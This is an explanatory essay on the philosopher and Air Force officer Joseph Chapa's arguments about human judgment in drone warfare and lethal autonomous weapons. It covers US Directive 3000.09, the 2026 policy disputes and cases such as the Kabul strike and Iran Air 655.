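# Joseph Chapa on human judgment and lethal autonomous weapons

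## Who Chapa is and what the dispute over autonomous weapons is about

Joseph Chapa is a US Air Force officer and philosopher who writes about the ethics of fighting at a distance, first with drones and more recently with weapons that use artificial intelligence. He flew the Predator, an armed drone whose crew can be thousands of miles from the battlefield, and later became the Department of the Air Force's first Chief Responsible AI Ethics Officer. Governments, soldiers and campaigners have argued for more than a decade about which decisions about killing in war people must make themselves and which they may give to a machine, and Chapa's work bears on that question. He writes in a personal capacity, and his views are not US government policy.

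Chapa earned his doctorate in philosophy at Oxford in 2020 with a thesis called *The Limits of Liability in War*, according to Marine Corps University's *Lieutenant Colonel Joseph O. Chapa, USAF*. In this literature, people are liable to attack if their own conduct means that attacking them does not wrong them. Besides holding the ethics post, Chapa has taught at the Marine Corps' Command and Staff College and served in a strategy group that works for the Air Force's Chief of Staff. Air University Press published his latest book in 2026. The press's profile, *Lt Col Joseph O. Chapa*, describes him as "soon retiring", so he may have left the service by now.

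His 2022 book, *Is Remote Warfare Moral?*, defends the use of drones partly on the ground that their crews can still exercise judgment close to the fight. He has also written journal articles on soldiers' virtues, on risk and sacrifice in drone warfare, and on whether AI can help with judgments of proportionality. Two short pieces from 2024 deal directly with human oversight of autonomous weapons. His 2026 book, *AI For The Rest of Us*, introduces the technology to general readers. According to the publisher's description, its premise is that cheap sensors will overwhelm commanders with data. AI might help them make sense of it, but machine learning "unwisely implemented" can also make them overconfident.

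### Remotely piloted and autonomous weapons

A remotely piloted aircraft such as the Reaper, the Predator's larger successor, has no one on board, but people still fly it. The crew watch the video from its cameras, identify a target and decide when to fire.

The US defines an autonomous weapon system as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Israel's Harpy NG, for example, is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds something to strike. It can search for enemy radars for up to nine hours. People choose the area and launch the weapon, but nobody chooses which radar it destroys.

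This definition doesn't require AI, and it covers some old weapons. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who oversaw the Pentagon office responsible for its autonomous weapons policy, made this point in an interview with Jordan Schneider, *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. By his count, about 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapons since the early 1980s. His example is the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun on warships. When too many missiles are coming in for the crew to handle, an operator can switch on an algorithm that targets and shoots at them. British military doctrine reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that understand higher-level intent. No existing weapon meets that standard, and a House of Lords committee criticised it as out of step with other countries' usage. The American definition is too broad, because it puts the Phalanx, to which few people object, in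 the same class as the Harpy and any future machine that hunts for people in a city.

The line between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons is also unintuitive. It depends on what the operator selected before launch. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. So a homing missile fired at one formation is semi-autonomous, even if nobody can call it back. A munition is autonomous if it flies to an area and uses an image classifier to look for any Russian tank, which Horowitz gives as an example of what is now feasible. The distinction is a poor guide to moral risk. Horowitz observes that a pilot who fires an ordinary radar-seeking missile has no control over it afterwards, and that the radar may be on top of a school.

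Three rules from just war theory, the philosophical tradition on when people may fight wars and how, give the moral argument its terms.

- Discrimination: combatants are permissible targets and non-combatants are not.
- Proportionality: the good that an attacker expects from an attack must outweigh the unintended harm.
- Necessity, as Chapa reads it: an attacker must choose the least harmful way to achieve the objective.

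Suppose the radar stands on the roof of a working hospital. A commander has to confirm that the radar is a military object, weigh destroying it against the likely deaths below, and then consider whether jamming it would be enough. A sensor that recognises radar signals helps with the first judgment but adds almost nothing to the other two. Much of the dispute over autonomous weapons is about who makes those judgments, and how long before the strike.

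### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The U.S. Department of Defense first issued its directive on autonomous weapons in November 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. The current version, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or fix one level for all weapons. It also does not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop", as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the revision. Chapa agrees that the directive has no such requirement, and he also thinks the phrase "human in the loop" is misleading.

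Some of the surrounding provisions are more concrete. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from an operator. Paul Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, reads this as ruling out weapons with no limits in time and geography. Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, notes that the 2023 revision kept the sentence on human judgment, added the geographic limit, and softened the wording on testing. Tests once had to "ensure" that a weapon would work as expected, and now have to "provide sufficient confidence" that it will.

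Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials at two points in their life.

| Review | Officials who must approve |
|---|---|
| Before formal development | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Research and Engineering; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Before fielding | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |

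In his summary for the magazine Providence, Chapa names a single panel for both reviews, with the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering on it. Under the directive, the acquisition chief takes that seat for the review before fielding. Scharre explains that one official used to hold both portfolios, but the Pentagon split the office in 2018 and the new directive divided the reviews between the successors. This small error doesn't affect Chapa's argument that the policy leaves "appropriate" undefined but settles who must decide what it means for each weapon.

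Before development, the officials check that the design leaves room for human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also need test plans and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they need a demonstration that trained operators can use the weapon lawfully, test results under realistic conditions that include an enemy's countermeasures, proof that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it does not behave as intended, and a completed legal review. A weapon that has passed must go through both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, targets or operating environment change substantially.

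Four kinds of weapon skip the senior reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- weapons under an operator's supervision that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attack, and that strike only materiel, meaning equipment and not people;
- weapons under an operator's supervision that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again by striking only materiel;
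- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against materiel.

The Phalanx on a crewed warship fits the second description. The exemption for uncrewed vehicles dates from 2023, and Scharre notes that it dropped an older requirement that people be physically present with the weapon, where they could shut it down by hand. No exemption covers an autonomous weapon that selects people as targets, so the directive permits such a weapon only after both reviews or with a waiver.

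In cases of "urgent military need", any of the reviewing officials may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the review requirements. The requirement to design for human judgment is in a different paragraph and would still apply, but in practice a waiver would remove the main occasion on which senior officials check that a weapon meets it.

Outsiders cannot tell how well any of this works. Human Rights Watch (2023) reported that, as of 2019, no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review. An official declined to comment on individual weapons at a January 2023 briefing. Nine months later, Pentagon officials still refused to discuss which systems they had reviewed or would review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

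The directive also covers less than its reputation suggests. It excludes mines and cyber weapons, and Horowitz, speaking to Schneider, stresses that it regulates how the Pentagon develops and fields weapons. He thinks the law of war and the separate Pentagon guidance that applies it are what keep people involved in battlefield decisions, and that these rules bind a commander equally whether the weapon is autonomous or a bow and arrow. Chapa likewise describes the reviews as one backstop among several.

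### The Anthropic dispute and the order to rewrite the directive

Few people outside defence policy had heard of Directive 3000.09 until February and March 2026. The Pentagon then took what the Arms Control Association, in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic had refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. According to Scharre in CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), the Pentagon held that it needed the most capable AI without such restrictions. Horowitz thought the dispute was needless because, as far as he knew, the Pentagon was not trying to put large language models into autonomous weapons. He also complained that nobody knew what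 "fully autonomous" meant.

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to rewrite the directive. The department had 90 days, until early September, NOTUS reported in *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter that a hasty revision could endanger American and allied troops. He asked what the Pentagon would do to limit the risks if the new text sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) made the letter public.

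Meanwhile, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill on June 10. One section would write two parts of the existing rules into law, the 2023 review process and the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". It would make the phrase more specific by requiring systems to allow for human supervision, include a way to intervene or stop them, and keep records of how they selected targets. The Arms Control Association noted that the draft also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so the bill would do little to slow its adoption.

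The directive's 2023 text was still the policy in late July 2026, when Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating its definitions and keeping its structure. A new version may have replaced it since then. Chapa's published comments on the directive date from 2024 and concern the 2023 text.

### "Meaningful human control"

Most of the international argument uses a different phrase, "meaningful human control". Starting in 2013, Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation, published a series of papers proposing that international law require such control over individual attacks. Many governments took up the idea, including some that had no interest in a ban. The phrase is easy to grasp, and it lets diplomats discuss what people must do without first agreeing on what an autonomous weapon is. They still disagree about what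 makes control meaningful, and that disagreement has continued in the UN talks on a possible treaty.

A weapon could meet one of the two standards and fail the other. Article 36's wording applies to each attack. The American wording applies to "the use of force" in general, so a commander could exercise judgment well in advance, for instance by sending a Harpy into an area that holds enemy radars and no civilians. An officer can also exercise judgment without later control, by thinking hard before launching a missile that nobody can recall, while an operator with two seconds to press a stop button has some control but hardly any time to judge. "Appropriate" is more flexible than "meaningful," which implies some minimum. When a salvo of missiles is closing on a ship, for example, the appropriate level of judgment over each shot may be none.

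They also differ in legal force. Article 36 wanted a rule that would bind states. The American standard is a department's internal policy, which a president can order rewritten in 90 days. The Senate draft would reduce both differences by turning the policy into law and adding the power to intervene, which is closer to control.

Chapa uses the American term, "judgment," for what he wants to protect. He coined the term "phronetic distance" for how far from the battlefield a person exercises that judgment.

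## Human judgment in Chapa's defense of remote warfare

Chapa introduced the term in *Human Judgment in Remote Warfare*, a chapter that E-International Relations published in 2021. His argument there that drone crews can judge as if they were close to the fight has five steps:

1. "Distance" in war has several meanings, and a person can be far from the fight in one sense and near it in another.
2. What matters for judgment is whether someone can see what is happening and still change the outcome.
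3. Many earlier long-range weapons took that ability away from the people who used them.
4. Reaper crews keep it, because they watch the target live and can hold their fire.
5. Crews do use it, and sometimes delay or refuse strikes that others have asked for.

The steps about Reaper crews are claims of fact. Chapa supports them mainly with what crews told him and another officer, Joseph Campo.

### Physical, psychological and phronetic distance

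Many objections to drones start from physical distance. A pilot 7,000 miles away runs no risk of dying, so leaders who use drones face less political backlash at home and may turn to force when they shouldn't. Chapa describes this "moral hazard" argument but sets it aside because it concerns the decision to fight, and he wants to know what a crew can do once it is watching a target.

Psychological distance is how remote the killing feels to the people who do it. Around 2010, Philip Alston, a UN investigator of extrajudicial killings, warned that drone crews might develop a "PlayStation mentality". Other critics wrote that operators fired at blips without fully grasping that the blips were people.

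Later evidence goes against the claim that drone crews are emotionally detached from killing. For *Distance in War* (2015), Campo interviewed more than 100 Predator and Reaper crew members who had fired weapons in combat. Nearly three quarters reported an emotional response to their first kill, and every one of them rejected the comparison with a video game. Four per cent were so averse to killing that they took steps to avoid it, half of them in secret. Campo also cites two Air Force studies. The 2011 study found emotional exhaustion in 14 to 26 per cent of drone crews, mostly because of shift work and long hours, and the 2014 study found moderate to extreme symptoms of post-traumatic stress in 4.3 per cent of operators. Peter Lee, who interviewed British Reaper crews, wrote of a "distance paradox", in which crews are a continent away from their targets but as close visually and emotionally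 as the airmen of the First World War were to theirs.

In the transcript of a 2024 talk, Chapa (2025) says that drone crews and the crews of fighters and bombers have "exactly the same" rates of high risk for post-traumatic stress. Campo was more careful, saying that nobody had the data to tell whether drone crews were more or less affected than other combatants.

Stress is poor evidence of good judgment. The strongest emotional responses Campo recorded concerned the safety of friendly troops on the ground, whom the crews had never met. That attachment may make crews more careful, but it could also make them quick to see a threat to those troops.

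Chapa distinguishes psychological distance, which concerns the war's effect on the crew, from phronetic distance, which concerns the crew's effect on the war. He took the word "phronetic" from Aristotle's *phronesis*, which translators render as "practical wisdom" or "prudence". Phronesis enables someone to know what to do in the circumstances, whereas courage enables them to act bravely. Aristotle distinguished phronesis from both scientific knowledge and skill at a particular task.

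In *Is Remote Warfare Moral?*, Chapa calls nearly the same thing the "judgment gap" and measures it from the point of judgment to the judgment's effects rather than to the battlefield. The newer wording works better for something like a cyberattack, which has effects but no obvious battlefield.

The term "phronetic distance" borrows from Aristotle in a slightly misleading way. Phronesis is a virtue, so a person who has it judges well, but phronetic distance concerns only where the judging happens. A wise crew and a foolish one in the same control station would have the same phronetic distance.

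### The two attempts on bin Laden

Chapa explains the idea with two American operations that didn't depend on drones. In August 1998, after al-Qaeda bombed two US embassies in East Africa, President Clinton ordered a cruise missile strike on a site near Khost, Afghanistan, where the US expected to find Osama bin Laden. Navy ships fired Tomahawks from the Arabian Sea, about 500 miles away. Bin Laden had planned to go to Khost, but on the road he asked his companions whether to go there or to Kabul, and they chose Kabul. The 9/11 Commission's *Staff Statement 6* records that the missiles hit their intended targets but killed no terrorist leaders.

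The missiles worked, but the information was out of date. The officer who launched them could not recall or redirect them. Being able to redirect them would not have helped, because he had no way of learning that bin Laden had gone elsewhere. He could exercise no judgment over the strike after launch. Chapa compares him to Henry V's archers at Agincourt, who also lost control of their arrows on release, though the arrows flew for only a few seconds.

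He puts the missiles' flight time at four to six hours, which must be wrong. Over 500 miles, that implies a speed of 83 to 125 miles an hour, but a Tomahawk cruises at about 550, so a direct flight would take around an hour. The longer figure may include time to prepare the strike. The mistake exaggerates the contrast with the archers, but an hour is still long enough for a car to take a different road.

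In 2011 President Obama sent special forces to bin Laden's compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. They had rehearsed inside a chain-link fence, but the compound's solid walls changed the airflow so much that the first helicopter had to make a forced landing. The second pilot saw this, could not tell whether enemy fire had caused it, and landed outside the walls. Officials in Washington then lost contact with the team for 20 to 25 minutes. During the raid the team killed bin Laden instead of capturing him.

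Chapa treats both the helicopter landings and the killing of bin Laden as judgments made on the spot. The landings are the better example, because the killing may have been decided before the helicopters took off. As Chapa acknowledges in a note, a special operations officer told the journalist Nicholas Schmidle that nobody had ever intended to take bin Laden prisoner.

The ship's officer was both physically and phronetically distant, while the raiders were close in both senses. Chapa claims that the Reaper separates the two kinds of distance.

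### What Reaper crews can see and refuse

A Reaper crew sees much more than the ship's officer did and much less than a soldier on the ground. Chapa quotes General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded coalition forces in Afghanistan, on the danger of thinking you understand a place when you have only seen it on a flat screen. Chapa therefore compares the Reaper with crewed aircraft, whose pilots also look at targets from thousands of feet up, often through a camera. On this view, the drone greatly increased physical distance in air warfare but left phronetic distance about the same. Being out of danger may even help. A Reaper pilot whom Chapa calls Lt Clifton told him that it was easier to stay calm and keep the big picture in mind than in a fighter.

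The crew must be able to see the target and must also have permission to act on what it sees. In many strikes a controller with the ground troops, known as a JTAC, directs the aircraft and clears it to fire, but the pilot remains responsible for the weapon and can decline to fire. Crews told Chapa that their commanders generally supported pilots who held fire. He warns that other countries now acquiring drones may not give crews the same freedom. He also does not extend his claim to every armed drone, since the operator of a cheap quadcopter carrying a grenade may see too little to judge anything.

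In March 2019, Chapa interviewed 31 Reaper crew members and support staff at two American air bases. They spoke anonymously, and he recorded more than eight hours of audio. He says he wanted first-hand perspectives and did not mean to draw qualitative or quantitative conclusions.

In one story, American troops were under fire from an enemy about 75 metres away. Their joint terminal attack controller (JTAC), who was disoriented, sent the drone crew an attack briefing with his own side's coordinates. The sensor operator, who runs the drone's camera, felt that something was wrong. The crew checked and told the JTAC that he had ordered a strike on himself. The pilot, Captain Andy, said, "You're not going to get that with a robot." He was imagining a robot that fires at whatever coordinates it receives. A program that compared the coordinates with the known positions of friendly troops might also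 have caught the mistake, and faster.

The judgment in Captain Shaun's story is harder to automate. He was watching two people who seemed to be planting a bomb in a culvert under a road in Afghanistan. Intelligence analysts and ground personnel watching the same video reported a bomb, and others began preparing an attack. Shaun's crew had doubts and stalled several times. Then the two figures walked up to a pair of adults, and the difference in size showed that the two were children. They had been pulling sticks out of the culvert to let the water flow.

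Shaun, however, was about 15,000 feet above the children in an MC-12, an unarmed surveillance plane with a crew on board, not a drone. Chapa uses the story to show that judgment is similar in crewed aircraft and drones. Shaun, who later flew Reaper drones, told him that interrupting a strike is easier in a Reaper because the pilot controls the weapon as well as the camera. But the people in the story who were watching from elsewhere misjudged the situation.

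Campo's evidence is broader. In his full thesis, he reports interviewing 113 people from 13 squadrons and leaving out two who were sure they had never killed anyone. When he asked about times they had nearly fired, 22 described stepping in to stop or delay a strike. In each case, they had orders to attack but looked again because something "did not feel right". All 22 believed that obeying at once would almost certainly have harmed civilians or caused other unintended damage.

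That is about a fifth of the 111 people Campo analysed, too many to dismiss easily as lucky anecdotes. But they were describing their own good conduct to a fellow drone pilot. Campo found his volunteers through their squadrons, and some squadrons picked the people he met. He also doesn't give the total number of strikes they considered, so his figure can't be turned into a rate of good judgment.

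Chapa uses both sets of interviews to challenge a 2013 prediction by the philosopher Rob Sparrow. Sparrow thought that because remote operators are in no danger, they would be more likely to wait for orders and to obey distant superiors. Clifton told Chapa that he had objected to three strikes that would have been legal, and that the JTAC held off each time. Kirkus Reviews' *Is Remote Warfare Moral?* describes the book's pilots as people who "disobey orders", but that overstates it, since a pilot who declines to fire is acting within his authority. These accounts show that remote crews sometimes push back, but Sparrow predicted a tendency, which could be tested only by comparing them with other crews.

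### Uruzgan and Kabul

The interviews are also skewed toward mistakes that crews caught in time to stop a strike. Crews remember those strikes, but a crew that misreads a scene usually sees no reason to stop.

On 21 February 2010, a Predator crew in Nevada followed three vehicles in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, for three and a half hours. An American special forces commander in a village seven miles away could not see the vehicles, and the crew's reports led him to believe that they held only armed insurgents on their way to attack him. The vehicles were carrying more than 30 civilians. A Kiowa helicopter, not the Predator, attacked with missiles and rockets, killing up to 23 people and wounding 12, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010).

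Major General Timothy McHale, who led the investigation, called the crew's reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional". Observers had spotted two children near the vehicles. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) reports that McHale also found that the crew ignored or played down information indicating the convoy was not an attacking force, and that command posts in Afghanistan failed to analyse what they received. He concluded that the ground commander had shown "tactical patience" by waiting for hours, but had received no better information in that time. McChrystal reprimanded four officers and admonished two more.

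The Predator crew did not behave as Sparrow predicted. Their reports helped produce the decision to attack, so they weren't passively waiting for orders. Distance from the fight also didn't make them indifferent to the troops they were supporting. The Kiowa's crew, who were much closer, stopped firing when they noticed brightly coloured clothing, a sign of women and children. The Predator crew had watched hours of video without concluding that women and children were present.

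Chapa could answer that Uruzgan shows what happens when the commander has the authority but the drone crew has the view of the scene. This answer relies on Shaun's suggestion that judgment works best when the same people have both, and it does not work for Kabul.

On 29 August 2021, three days after a bombing at Kabul airport killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghans, US forces tracked a white Toyota for eight hours and destroyed it with a Hellfire missile. The strike killed three men and seven children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The Air Force Inspector General's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) concluded that the people involved sincerely believed the car was an imminent threat. It found no violation of law and blamed "execution errors", confirmation bias and breakdowns in communication.

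Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* shows how the confirmation bias worked. The team was looking for a white Corolla, the most common car in the country. They saw Ahmadi's boss hand him a laptop bag like one in the intelligence on the airport attack, and they mistook his water bottles for explosives. Children were visible on the video two minutes before the launch, although the inspector general said a viewer would have had to be looking for them. CIA analysts elsewhere reportedly noticed signs of children, but their warning did not reach the strike team in time. Airwars (2023), a group that tracks civilian deaths, read a partly released military inquiry and found that trees and an overhang had also blocked the camera's view.

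The judgment gap in Kabul was small by Chapa's measure, because the strike team could watch the target live and had the authority to wait. But they had already made a mistake, and they used the eight hours to collect evidence for it. Chapa's stories show that remote crews *can* exercise judgment close to the fight, which is all the chapter strictly claims. Defending remote warfare on that ground also requires that they do so reliably, and at least about as well as other crews.

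The little comparative evidence that exists is unfavourable to drones. The military analyst Larry Lewis compared drones with crewed aircraft in Afghanistan in a study that was still mostly classified in 2013. According to a summary quoted in Geographical Imaginations' *Drones and civilian casualties in Afghanistan* (2013), drone strikes caused about as many civilian casualties per incident but were "an order of magnitude more likely" to cause any. Remoteness may not be the reason, since drones may have flown different missions against different targets. Zenko and Wolf also warn, in *Are Drones More Precise Than Manned Aircraft?*, that no wholly reliable or independently verifiable data exist. Still, the finding fits poorly with Chapa's statement in the book that remote operations "can be just as discriminate, proportionate, and necessary" as those of crewed aircraft.

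### What reviewers thought the book left out

Reviewers mostly accepted Chapa's portrait of the crews. Darren Cronshaw, an Australian army chaplain, liked the chapter on soldiers' virtues best. Cronshaw (2024) concluded from it that drone crews need less physical courage than infantry, but need moral courage and extra practical wisdom. Christopher Coyne, reviewing the book for the Independent Institute, thought Chapa had convincingly refuted the "PlayStation" charge.

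Coyne objected that just war theory is extremely hard to apply. Its users have to weigh harms they can't foresee or measure, and people deciding on a war tend to find their own side just. He cited the journalist David Rohde, a prisoner of the Taliban for seven months, who described the terror of hearing drones overhead without knowing whom they were tracking. Civilians nearby felt it too. Chapa's concept misses this harm entirely, because a drone that circles for hours so that its crew can judge carefully also frightens people below the whole time.

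The Publishers Weekly reviewer of *Is Remote Warfare Moral?* (2022) found the book "somewhat self-serving" and its conclusions "preordained", and complained that Chapa avoids asking whether drones will lead to "more wars more often". The complaint is fair, because a crew has no say in whether the war should be happening, however well it judges a target. In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Is Remote Warfare Moral*, the political scientist Christine Sixta Rinehart asked for more policy analysis and more about sensor operators. The friendly-fire story supports her second point, since the sensor operator was the first to sense that something was wrong.

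### Moving people further back

Kuennen (2023), an Air Force captain who admired the book, thought it gave too much space to the past. In the last chapter, Chapa notes that AI could widen the judgment gap, and Kuennen wanted him to explore this in much more detail.

Chapa raised the problem briefly at the end of his 2021 chapter, warning that militaries that use AI in targeting risk eroding human judgment in some situations where it is crucial. He asks developers and commanders to decide "where in the battlespace human judgment ought to be preserved", as well as which tasks they can automate, because people, not targeting systems, have often caught errors that would have led to catastrophic strikes. That is a good reason to be careful about removing people from targeting. But in Uruzgan and Kabul people introduced the errors, so a commander deciding where to keep human judgment would need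 to know how often people catch errors and how often they introduce them.

By 2024 Chapa was unsure how autonomous weapons would affect the people who use them. When a student at his talk asked whether the weapons would make their users apathetic, he replied, "I don't think anybody knows." Drones moved crews physically away from their targets, while autonomy moves people further back in the chain of causes that leads to a death. He suspects they will feel less connected to the harm. He mentioned *Ender's Game*, a novel in which a boy fights a real war believing it is a simulation, and worried that young officers might pick off targets without recognising them as human and so learn vice instead of virtue. He declined to take a strong view because outsiders had been confident about drone crews and had been wrong, but he said he doesn't want the military to be ten years into using these systems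 before it starts asking about their effects on users.

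## Where Chapa would keep human judgment and where he would use machines

Chapa had firmer views on which targeting tasks a machine could take over. He set them out in November 2024, in an essay for Providence and a talk in Washington. The essay begins by noting that Pentagon officials have reassured audiences at many conferences he has attended that policy will always keep a "human in-the-loop". Chapa replies that this has never been the policy.

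### The trouble with "human in the loop"

The misunderstanding appears, for example, in an article in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal. The article quotes Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, as saying, "There is always a human responsible for the use of force." It then describes keeping a human in the loop for lethal decisions as current policy. But Hicks promised only that a human would be responsible, which doesn't require a human in the loop. A commander who launches a Harpy is responsible for what it hits, even though no person chose the particular radar it attacks.

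Chapa slightly overstates the opposite case when he writes that the phrase appears only once in all of the Pentagon's strategy and policy, in a passage on nuclear weapons. DiNapoli (2026), an Army lawyer who dislikes the phrase as much as Chapa does, quotes a 2021 Pentagon press release in *The End of the Loop*, according to which the rules of engagement for small drones "still require a human in the loop". His example shows that the rules for a particular mission can require a human in the loop even though the department's general policy does not.

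The nuclear passage comes from the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which commits the United States to keeping a human in the loop for every action critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. A 2024 White House framework then prohibited agencies from using AI to remove that person. DiNapoli still treats the rule as US policy in 2026, but both documents date from the Biden administration, and a later president can replace them without asking Congress.

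Chapa's main complaint about the phrase "in the loop" is that it means little until someone specifies which loop they mean. His example is the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. A fighter pilot finds an aircraft on radar, establishes that it is hostile and fires. The missile flies to a set volume of sky, switches on its own radar, finds the aircraft and calculates how to intercept it. The pilot is in the loop if it includes the decision to fire, but not if it covers only the choice of flight path.

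The directive gives a clearer answer than the slogan does. The pilot selected the target, so the AMRAAM is semi-autonomous.

DiNapoli makes the same point with adaptive cruise control. A driver who sets the speed and steers is in the loop of driving the car, but only supervises the narrower loop that keeps a safe distance from the car ahead. He also objects that the phrase "in the loop" sets no minimum for what the person does, so it covers an officer who approves each target after a one-second glance.

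Chapa also objects that describing people by their position in a machine's loop assumes that the machine's job is already settled and that someone must now find a place for the person. He would define the human task first and then ask where a machine could help. For example, a commander who has to stop an enemy fleet must decide which ships count as hostile, how many civilian deaths sinking them could justify, and whether a less harmful plan would work. Software might help by sorting radar returns. Someone who started with the software would probably ask only when an officer should press the button.

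This is good advice, but it doesn't specify which tasks belong to people. The essay doesn't either, and leaves that to the directive's senior reviews and the law of war. Chapa concedes that autonomous weapons bring new risks, but adds that all new weapons do. He was more specific in the talk.

### Aircraft, ships and tanks

Chapa gave an impromptu talk on 1 November 2024 at an annual conference on Christianity and national security (Diddams, 2025, *Joseph Chapa on Military Ethics and AI*). Because he spoke impromptu, it is unfair to read too much into his exact wording. He began by rejecting both the view that competition with China is so urgent that the United States must throw out the just war rules and the view that those rules forbid military AI and leave it to America's rivals. He then went through three scenarios and asked whether a machine could satisfy discrimination and proportionality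 in each.

Chapa's easiest case is air combat between two capable militaries. He thinks technology has solved discrimination here, because American crews have identified enemy aircraft they could not see with their own eyes for decades. The sky also contains few kinds of objects, so a machine only has to tell enemy aircraft from civilian and friendly ones. He expects proportionality to "take care of itself", since civilians are rarely close to a fighter during an air war.

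Ships are a similar case. Sensors can probably tell an aircraft carrier from a cruise ship, and bystanders would be at risk only if the two were close together, for example in a harbour.

Chapa then made the naval case harder by supposing that the enemy sometimes uses civilian fishing boats for military purposes. He named no country, but China's maritime militia, which operates fishing vessels, is an obvious candidate. A sensor can recognise a fishing boat, but whether the boat is a legitimate target depends on what its crew is doing. The commander may know about the enemy's habits from intelligence that the weapon doesn't have. Chapa would put this problem "on the shelf" for people to solve and let machines go on distinguishing carriers from cruise ships.

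His third target is a tank on land. Radar aimed at the ground also picks up houses, railways and terrain, so discrimination is harder, though he thinks it may be possible. Proportionality depends entirely on where the tank is. If it is dozens of miles from the nearest civilian, there is little civilian harm to weigh. If the enemy has parked it in a schoolyard, destroying it may kill children, and recognising the tank correctly does not settle whether that is justified.

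Chapa concludes that Western militaries should start developing and testing these weapons where both rules are easiest to meet. That order is sensible, but the fishing boats show that the enemy helps determine which cases are easy. An enemy who learns that American machines ignore fishing boats, or refer them to a slow human reviewer, has a reason to use more of them. A human therefore has to keep checking whether the easy cases are still easy.

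The scenarios also leave out surrender. If the crew of a crippled destroyer has stopped fighting, attackers must spare them, but a machine that has learned to recognise destroyers would still classify the ship as a destroyer, just as it did before.

### Iran Air 655 and the Patriot losses

Two disasters show how hard the supposedly easy case can be. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655, an airliner bound for Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its crew mistook the Airbus for an F-14 fighter descending towards them.

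Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the US investigation, found that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded the plane climbing and transmitting a civilian code. But crew members under stress reported that it was descending. One of them also linked it to a military code, which probably came from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both airliners and Iranian fighters. A machine that acted on the Aegis data might not have fired.

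That is a limited point in favour of automation. Aegis measured the aircraft's height and speed but did not identify it. Its large screens also left out altitude, so the crew had to read it from a smaller display and work out for themselves whether the plane was climbing. The best evidence that this was an airliner included a flight timetable and a map of civilian air routes, which do not come from radar. A cruder program with a rule to fire at any aircraft that left a military airfield, approached the ship and ignored warnings would also have shot down flight 655.

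Chapa's confidence about proportionality assumes that the attacker has identified the target correctly. In the air, one misidentification can kill hundreds of people. He was also imagining a full-scale air war, in which most airlines would presumably stop flying. But in 1988 airliners were still crossing the Gulf while American and Iranian forces fought below them. So the easy case is limited to air combat in skies that civilians have left.

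In Iraq in 2003, Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. In both cases the first mistake was the Patriot system's misclassification of the aircraft. It classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The British board of inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that the classification criteria were too broad and that the aircraft's identification equipment had probably failed. The crew that shot it down also lacked the communications that would have shown them the wider air picture. They had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence.

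A person approved the shot at the Tornado, which supports Chapa's view that a human in the loop is the wrong safeguard. The crew had neither the time nor the information to make a judgment. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, reported in 2005 that Patriot units operated largely automatically and that their crews had learned to trust the software. It also noted that, with 41,000 coalition sorties and about 60 Patriot units, batteries had millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft, so even a tiny error rate could kill people.

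Chapa was wrong to call discrimination in the air solved, because in these three cases people and machines confused enemy, civilian and friendly aircraft, the categories he listed. He may still be right that discrimination is harder on land.

### Knowing when not to trust the machine

In *Artificial Intelligence and The Just War Proportionality Principle* (2024), Chapa argues that militaries must teach commanders enough about AI to know when not to rely on it. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's distinction between an act being right relative to the evidence a person has and being right relative to the facts.

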